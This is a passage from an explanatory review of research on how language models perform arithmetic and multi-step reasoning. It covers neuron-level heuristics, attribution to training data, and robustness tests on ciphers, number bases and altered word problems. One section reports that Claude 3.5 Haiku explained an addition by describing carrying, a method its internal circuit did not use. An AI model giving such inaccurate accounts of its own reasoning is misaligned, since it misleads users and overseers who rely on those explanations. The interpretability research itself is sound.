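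A few attention heads turned out to carry the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. From about the middle of the network onwards, feed-forward layers then built up the answer there. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were necessary for most of the model's performance on an operation. (A neuron here is a single unit of a feed-forward layer, which responds to some inputs and raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens.)

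An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or a property of just one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether it was even.

Several rules together can give the answer to 226 − 68, though no single rule does. The table is a simplified illustration in which each rule adds one point to every number that fits it. The rule for 150 to 180 comes from the real neuron, and the other two are examples of the same general kinds.

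| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, scores highest because it fits every rule. If the neurons for the range 140 to 165 responded only weakly, 168 would score almost as highly. The model's actual mistakes seem to have a similar cause. The sums it got wrong matched at least as many rules as the sums it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

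Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other sums. The fall was partial because other rules still supported the answer.

They also examined saved copies of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of its training. At every stage they tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules replaced, though Pythia was already fairly good at arithmetic by step 23,000.

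"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models it studies use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table for arithmetic. The model can't have a separate neuron for each subtraction, because only 3,200 neurons are important for subtraction, while whole numbers up to 1,000 allow about half a million subtractions without a negative result. A rule about results between 150 and 180 also applies to pairs of numbers that never appeared together in training. The rule therefore counts as procedural knowledge, but it is very limited because it covers only one operation and one range of results.

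The finding may depend on how models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas the method children learn works on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. The researchers also chose which categories of rule to look for, so a more unified mechanism could look like a collection of rules.

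### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced the model's feed-forward neurons with 30 million "features", trained to imitate the feed-forward layers while being easier to interpret. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, produces a graph of the features that led to the answer for a given prompt. The researchers can then test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

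For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum's rough size, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other computed the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path involves recall, because the model has memorised the addition table for single digits. But the table has only 100 entries, and the model uses it to add numbers of any size in the range tested, so the stored results are one part of a procedure that works on new cases.

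When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

A model can therefore describe a textbook method that it didn't use. It gives such an explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't affect that answer. Reasoning traces can still be useful, because their steps come before the answer and the model can read them as it continues. But a line such as "47 − 28 = 19" doesn't show how the model found 19.

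The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples show that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### Narrow rules with wide uses

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model has to add 36 to 59 to predict the last digit of the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using its addition table.

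The model can also use a result as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed towards the answer 9. But other features detected that a multiplication was still to come, and the model used the 9 to reach 27.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested reuse more systematically by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. It used the method of Nikankin and colleagues to find the important neurons for each format. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Switching off the shared neurons damaged performance in all three formats, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

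Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. They conclude that the failures come from differences in how active the shared neurons are, not from separate circuits.

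The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The researchers copied the activity of neurons in late layers, at the position where the model was about to give its answer. By then those neurons carry most of the information about the right answer, so copying their activity could repair a mistake whatever its cause. The experiment does show that the neurons have much the same effect on the output in every format.

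Sharing neurons across formats also didn't make the models equally accurate in all of them. The 8-billion-parameter model got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. Each rule covers a narrow set of numbers but applies in many contexts, though more reliably in some than in others.

### One algorithm or many rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a more unified procedure in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the positions of two numbers on the helix to get the position of their sum.

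A clock face with ten positions shows the principle. The digit 6 sits at 216° and the digit 9 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. Position along the length of the helix represents a number's overall size, which a circle alone would lose.

This account has a lot in common with the two paths in Claude, since the circle can supply the last digit and the climb can supply the rough size. Neurons that each respond to a range or a remainder might also carry out the rotation together. The disagreement may therefore be partly about the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues, commenting on earlier work about similar repeating patterns, argue that such patterns are only part of a more complex mechanism.

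A single model may use both heuristics and exact computation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that heuristics help explain how models compare quantities, but its methods can't rule out exact computation alongside them.

Transformers can learn an exact procedure. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer trained to add multi-digit numbers, whose method the researchers verified in full. They then inserted this model into a larger untrained one and trained the combined model to add and subtract. It reused much of the addition circuit for subtraction. If general-purpose models rely on partial rules, the cause is more likely to be their training or how their input encodes numbers than a limit of the architecture.

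### Choosing the operation before calculating

All of this concerns single calculations, but a word problem also requires a model to decide what to calculate. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured the two skills separately in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* To test whether a model could decide what to calculate, they replaced the numbers in GSM8K problems with letters and asked for an expression. For example, if somebody earns $x an hour and works for y minutes, the answer is x × (y/60). To test calculation, they gave the model the finished expression and asked for its value.

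Without a reasoning trace, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were better at set-up than at calculation. The table shows the average gain across four models, in percentage points, when they could write out their steps.

| Task | Gain from writing out the steps |
|---|---|
| Full word problem | 62.8 |
| Calculating a given expression | 58.7 |
| Writing the expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| Writing the expression with letters | 6.7 |

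Written steps apparently help mainly because they break a long calculation into short ones. This makes sense if a model's arithmetic consists of rules that work well for one small sum at a time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model still correctly set up only 45.7% of the expressions with letters.

In that model, the two skills also occurred at different depths. On simple problems answered in a single pass, the choice of operation appeared at layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrived at the final position at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18.

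Cheng and colleagues confirmed the order by copying the model's activity in these middle layers from a problem with the answer x − y into a problem that called for 5 + 3. The model's preferred answer switched from 8 to 2. The first problem contained no numbers, so the copied activity must have carried the instruction to subtract, which later layers applied to 5 and 3. The effect was almost the same when the two problems were worded completely differently.

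This is the best direct evidence that a model represents which calculation to do separately from carrying it out, in a form that doesn't depend on particular numbers. But the transferred instruction was usually only a choice among four operations. Setting up a slope problem requires choosing three operations in the right order and tracking which number belongs to which point, and the main experiments did not test procedures that long.

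### Tracing a mechanism to its training text

None of these studies shows which training documents produced the mechanisms. To find out, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) adapted influence functions in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They measured each document's influence on how well one component performs its function, rather than on the probability of an answer, and considered only that component's parameters.

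They applied the method mainly to induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of B. The procedure is very simple and works for any A and B.

The documents that most influenced the induction heads had repetitive structures. They included XML files, LaTeX, database records and a short meaningless string repeated many times. Documents that influenced one induction head also tended to influence the others, but not heads with different functions.

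Chen and colleagues checked the scores by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential documents, at most 10% of the data, made the heads develop later or more weakly, while repeating them made the heads develop sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random documents had no such effect. The models' ability to use earlier text in a prompt rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

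They also had a language model write programs that imitate the patterns in the influential documents. Adding this artificial text raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% at the end of the training interval. Patterns taken from the smallest model worked better in the largest model than patterns taken from the largest model itself.

The documents that taught this procedure shared a structure rather than any particular content, as Ruis and colleagues suggest for mathematical methods. Here, retraining confirmed the documents' effect and showed that influence scores can identify useful pretraining data, at least over a short period in small models.

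However, the heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without the influential documents. They continued to develop even when the researchers excluded 95% of the data during the critical period. The influential documents changed how soon the model learned the procedure, but ordinary text was enough to teach it. The same may be true of the slope pages in the Cohere study.

Chen and colleagues did not trace any arithmetic neurons. Applying their method to the neuron for results between 150 and 180 would show whether the neuron developed from subtractions with results in that range or from numerical text more generally.

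### The apparent conflict with the Cohere study

Ruis and colleagues found that models drew on training text differently when answering arithmetic and slope questions than when answering factual ones. Merullo and colleagues, however, found that arithmetic and factual recall are fragile in the same way. Both findings could be true if the sequence of steps a model writes is general, while each small calculation relies on narrow stored rules.

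The two studies measure different things. The Cohere scores cover the whole reasoning trace, in which the results of the calculations are only a few tokens. Accuracy on a word problem depends heavily on those tokens, since one wrong calculation usually makes the answer wrong. The Cohere scores could therefore mainly reflect the general steps, while the fall in accuracy after the edit could mainly reflect the calculations.

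Partial rules would also explain why the Cohere study found so few stored sums among the influential documents. If a model gets 19 from 47 − 28 by combining a rule about size with a rule about last digits, a page containing that exact subtraction has no special importance, because thousands of other subtractions would have helped form the same rules. Consistent with this, the most common specific label for documents that influenced the arithmetic answers was similar arithmetic on other numbers.

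A less likely explanation is that curvature made influence functions insensitive to stored sums. Influence functions divide by the curvature, so they give more weight to the flat directions that Merullo and colleagues removed, up to the limit set by damping. They should have detected sums stored in those directions relatively easily, unless the model had learned the sums so well that their gradients had almost vanished.

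Cheng and colleagues' results support the proposed division most directly, and the sheep problem illustrates it. The evidence that the steps are general is weaker than the evidence that the calculations use partial rules. In the Cohere study, documents that helped with slopes did not tend to help with linear equations, so "general" may mean only that a method works for any numbers within one type of problem. The calculations are not entirely narrow either, since Claude uses the same addition feature for sums and for journal citations.

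An experiment on the edited OLMo-2 model could refute this reading. Researchers would let the edited and unedited models write their own steps but have a calculator fill in the result of every calculation. If the edit damaged only arithmetic, the two models should solve about the same number of problems. If the edited model still did much worse, choosing the steps must also depend on the directions that the edit removed. Giving both models the versions of the problems with letters instead of numbers would test the same prediction without a calculator.

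The claim about narrow calculations needs a separate test. Researchers could remove every subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, and no other arithmetic, from a model's training text. If the model relies on rules for particular ranges, it should do noticeably worse on subtractions with results in that range than on those just outside it, but if it has a general procedure for subtraction, it should do about equally well on both.

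## Where learned procedures carry over and where they fail

Researchers can also look for procedures in a model's behavior, by changing a problem in a way that doesn't affect the method for solving it. A model with a general method should do about as well as before, while a model that relies on stored text should do worse the less the problem resembles what people usually write. The best-known tests of this kind date from 2022 to 2024, and developers have since replaced the models involved, but the results still show where a method can fail to generalize.

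### Common numbers and common ciphers

If a model retrieves stored answers to arithmetic problems, it should do better on problems with numbers that occur often in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* on three models trained on the Pile. The largest, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got 35.9% of products right when it was shown two examples and then asked to multiply a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the rarest tenth. For addition, it averaged 88.2%, and the gap was 16.8 points.

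GPT-J multiplied more accurately with numbers that were common in its training data, but this gap doesn't prove that it had stored the products. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and 10 × 37 is easier than 87 × 37 by any method. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23. But training on common numbers would also strengthen narrow arithmetic rules, such as a neuron for results between 150 and 180. When the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, GPT-J was almost perfect after eight examples and the gap nearly vanished.

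In a harder version, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "plus" with the symbol #, so the model had to work out the operation from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers grew from 18.1 to 38.5 points. The extra examples mainly helped with common numbers, which the model already handled best.

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "dbu" with a shift of 1 and "ecv" with a shift of 2. Decoding means counting back the same number of places, so the method is the same whatever the size of the shift. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. People writing online mostly use shifts of 1, 3 (Julius Caesar's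 choice) and 13 (a convention on message boards). GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three shifts and less than 3% on the other 22.

The prompt gave the size of the shift and an example, so GPT-4 had the instructions it needed. It might have learned the method and still converted individual letters incorrectly. To decode "ecv" with a shift of 2, a model has to convert e to c, c to a and v to t. For a shift of 3, it could have memorised such pairs from web pages about Caesar's cipher, but for a shift of 2 it would have to count.

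Small differences in accuracy per letter become large ones over a sentence. "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" has 42 letters. A model that gets each letter right 98% of the time will decode 43% of such sentences perfectly (0.98⁴²), while one that gets each letter right 90% of the time will decode about 1%.

However, GPT-4 decoded that sentence, with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Independent slips would have produced misspelt words instead. The first four words have the right lengths and the fourth is correct, but the rest is invented. The model seems to have filled the gaps with likely English. It also decoded 51% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 13, but only 13% of improbable strings of words, which fits this explanation. The difference comes from the model's training to produce probable text, which can override a calculation,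 and neither retrieval nor a general procedure predicts it.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They report that it closed most of the gap between common and rare tasks. It scored 99.9% at forming a word from the second letter of each word in a list, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. It also decoded ordinary sentences about as well with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13.

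Probable text had a weaker but still measurable influence on o1-preview. Across shift ciphers, the model's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. For less probable sentences, it was less accurate with the rare shift than with the common one, and it used far more tokens on the rare shift even when it was equally accurate. It apparently had a method that worked for any shift but required more computation for unfamiliar ones. Training text can also reduce the bias directly. In *Programming by Backprop*, a model's accuracy varied less between shifts when it had been trained on a cipher's code.

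### Familiar tasks under changed rules

A stored sum can give the wrong answer if the rules change. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 35, we first add 7 and 5, which makes one nine with three left over. We write 3, carry 1, and add the remaining digits to get 63. A model that recalls the base-10 sum will answer 62. Adding columns and carrying works the same way in both bases, so a model that has learned the method in a general form should do about equally well in each.

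In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 two-digit addition problems in five bases. To check that it understood each base, they also asked it for the number after a given one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Base | Next number | Addition, no steps requested | Addition, with written steps | With written steps and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
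| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Wu and colleagues admit that the bases may differ in difficulty, since base 11 needs an extra digit. But base 9 is barely harder than base 8, and GPT-4 scored 59 points lower on it when it didn't write out its steps.

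The last column is the best evidence that GPT-4 had learned something more general than a set of memorized sums. Sixteen worked examples with other numbers raised its score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. So few examples could hardly have taught it addition from nothing, so it probably had most of the procedure already and needed help applying it in base 9. Wu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. Across their tasks, models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones too.

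Newer models still do poorly on some unfamiliar puzzles. *A2RBench* (2026) is a set of abstract reasoning tasks, some of which replace familiar symbols with others to measure how far accuracy drops. On a subset of 108 tasks, GPT-5 solved 38%, GPT-5.4 23% and GPT-5.2 18%. GPT-5, the oldest of the three, used about three times as many tokens as the other two, which may explain why it did best. Low scores on such a test may therefore reflect how many tokens a model used as well as its ability.

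### Longer chains of steps

Long multiplication repeats a few simple steps. For 7 × 49, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6, then multiply 7 by 4 and add the 6 to get 34, giving 343. Larger numbers take more of the same steps. If a model applies this general method, its accuracy should fall only as fast as errors in individual steps accumulate. If it instead matches pieces of problems it has seen, it should do well while the pieces are familiar and fail abruptly when they aren't.

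In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on every written step didn't help with the larger problems, and neither did continuing to train it long after its accuracy had levelled off.

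To test whether the model was matching pieces of its training examples, Dziri and colleagues split each solution into partial calculations and counted how often each one, together with the steps leading to it, appeared in those examples. For instance, a training example for 7 × 39 has the same first step as 7 × 49. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in training far more often than those behind wrong answers. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning.

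Some of that difference comes from how matches were counted. The partial calculations came from the model's own working, and a wrong step such as 7 × 9 = 64 can't match any training example, because those contain only correct steps. Wrong answers would therefore have fewer matches even if the model were following the general method and making occasional slips. The failure on larger problems is better evidence that the model had not learned the general method.

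When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it remembered the products from pretraining. But there are 810,000 products of this size, and most must be rare in any text, so the model may instead have reached the answers by a method its working didn't show. Dziri and colleagues also found that it had learned shortcuts, such as getting the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers. This resembles one of the two paths Claude used to add 36 and 59.

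Dziri and colleagues also argue from theory that transformers will fail at long problems. If each step has a fixed chance of error and later steps rarely cancel the mistake, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With 99% accuracy per step, a model would solve 82% of 20-step problems but only 13% of 200-step ones. The argument is sound, but it applies to anyone who works without checking, not just transformers. A model that finds and corrects its own mistakes can avoid this decline.

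### New names and numbers

Changing the details of a published question is a more direct test for memorised answers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1% and o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions may have been in the models' training data. They also proposed that models imitate reasoning steps from that data and can't truly reason.

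Most of these drops are too small to support such a broad conclusion. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points, so o1-preview's drop could be due to chance. Some of the figures also look unreliable. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned variant scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, but the results list both at 25.6% on the new versions, with the same margin of error.

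Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. If a question is hard for a model, the model will probably fail many versions of it, so fifty versions of one question can't be treated as fifty independent questions. Once they allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant when they worded or laid out the example solutions differently.

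The re-evaluation covers only older models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't show how current reasoning models would score. But it changes how the original result should be interpreted, because a model that does worse with larger numbers may have the right method but be weak at arithmetic, as we would expect from the circuit studies.

Yang and colleagues, and Bordt and Pawelczyk, produced clearer evidence of contamination by deliberately adding test items to the training data. A model that has stored the answers to such items should do worse when the questions use new numbers. But changing the numbers would not detect the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3, because a model that has learned the style of a test will still do well on new questions in that style.

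### Problems with no answer to retrieve

The surest way to rule out a stored answer is to set a problem that nobody has solved. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they make two equilateral triangles with unit sides that share a side. For large n, Erdős found arrangements with at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

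In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to the updated version of *Simplex volumes in hyperplane arrangements* (2025), the model showed that for infinitely many n the exponent can stay above 1 by a fixed amount. Soon after, Will Sawin proved that an exponent of 1.014 is possible. The exact maximum is still unknown, because the best upper limit, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3.

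Noga Alon writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that mathematicians commonly believed Erdős was right, so a model that retrieved its answer from the literature would have supported the conjecture. Alon calls the disproof an outstanding achievement, but one success doesn't show how often such a model fails on problems of this kind.

Measuring a success rate would require many problems whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) assesses how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own, but such a test can rule out stored answers only if its solutions are missing from the training text.

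The model could still have produced the disproof by recombining known methods, because a proof of a new theorem usually rests on older theorems, and a new physics calculation can consist entirely of standard techniques. Whether this counts as retrieval depends largely on what the model recombines. If it selects a known technique and carries it out on expressions that no one has written down before, it is using procedural knowledge. It might instead join passages of stored derivations, but in a long calculation each step has to fit the result of the one before, and the stored text won't contain those particular results, so the model has to adapt the passages to some extent. A correct answer alone can't show whether models can also invent methods.

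### Facts that take reasoning to recall

Reasoning can also help a model retrieve facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google Research and the Technion, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and checking whether it could supply the missing name without reasoning. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two asking for the band and two asking for the club, and requiring it to get all four right in most attempts.

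GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%. Across the models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not state directly, but at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test.

No calculation leads from Oasis to the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that the reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has stored, much as people sometimes recover a forgotten name by thinking about related things. The model might also infer some answers from other facts, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. But for facts that take only one step, recall is the simpler explanation.

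A long reasoning trace therefore doesn't prove that a model worked out its answer. In these cases the procedure, if there is one, searches memory for a stored answer. The study also adds newer evidence on the effect of frequency. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning reduced that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. As with o1-preview and the ciphers, reasoning helped most with unfamiliar material, but the model still did better on familiar material.

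### Four ways a procedure can fail

A model that gets a multi-step problem wrong may have learned the method but failed to carry it out. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short chess openings would be legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting positions. It gave the new positions correctly every time but was right about only 53.6% of the openings, compared with 87.8% for the normal positions and 50% for guessing. GPT-4 had the same problem in base 9, where it usually gave the next number correctly but got most of the sums wrong. Worked examples largely fixed the errors in base 9.

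A model can also choose the right steps but get a calculation wrong. A calculator fixes this kind of error but doesn't help if the model has chosen the wrong steps. When Długosz and colleagues had Phi-2 write out its solutions in words, it did significantly worse on the new versions of the GSM8K questions than on the originals. When it wrote a short Python program instead and a computer ran it, the difference was no longer significant. This suggests Phi-2 could set up the altered problems about as well as the originals but had trouble with their arithmetic.

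Models often choose wrong steps because of a problem's wording. In one question by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Their arithmetic was correct, and in many school problems a phrase such as "but five of them" calls for subtraction. The table shows how adding an irrelevant clause like this one affected accuracy, compared with adding relevant ones.

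| Model | New names and numbers (%) | One more relevant clause (%) | Two more relevant clauses (%) | One irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

These questions are slightly unfair, because school problems rarely include a number that doesn't matter, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether small kiwis count, but this doesn't excuse every mistake. Another question gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. Instead of adding up the current prices, o1-preview took 10% off each one. Seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause didn't help most of the models. They still used the extra number in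 their calculations.

Finally, a model may manage each step but fail to combine them. One of the questions with extra clauses asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that gets cheaper after 10 minutes and again after 25, with a discount if the bill exceeds $10. Each step is easy, but the model has to apply them in the right order and to the right minutes. The first extra clause cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy to 79% of what it had been. If the second had lowered it by the same proportion, the model would have scored about 50%, but it scored 37.5%. The second clause may be harder, or keeping track of more conditions may cause errors. Fine-tuning the similar Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause made it slightly better at those questions but worse at questions with two. However, o1-preview answered the longest questions as well as the shortest, so the weakness depends on the model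 and its training.
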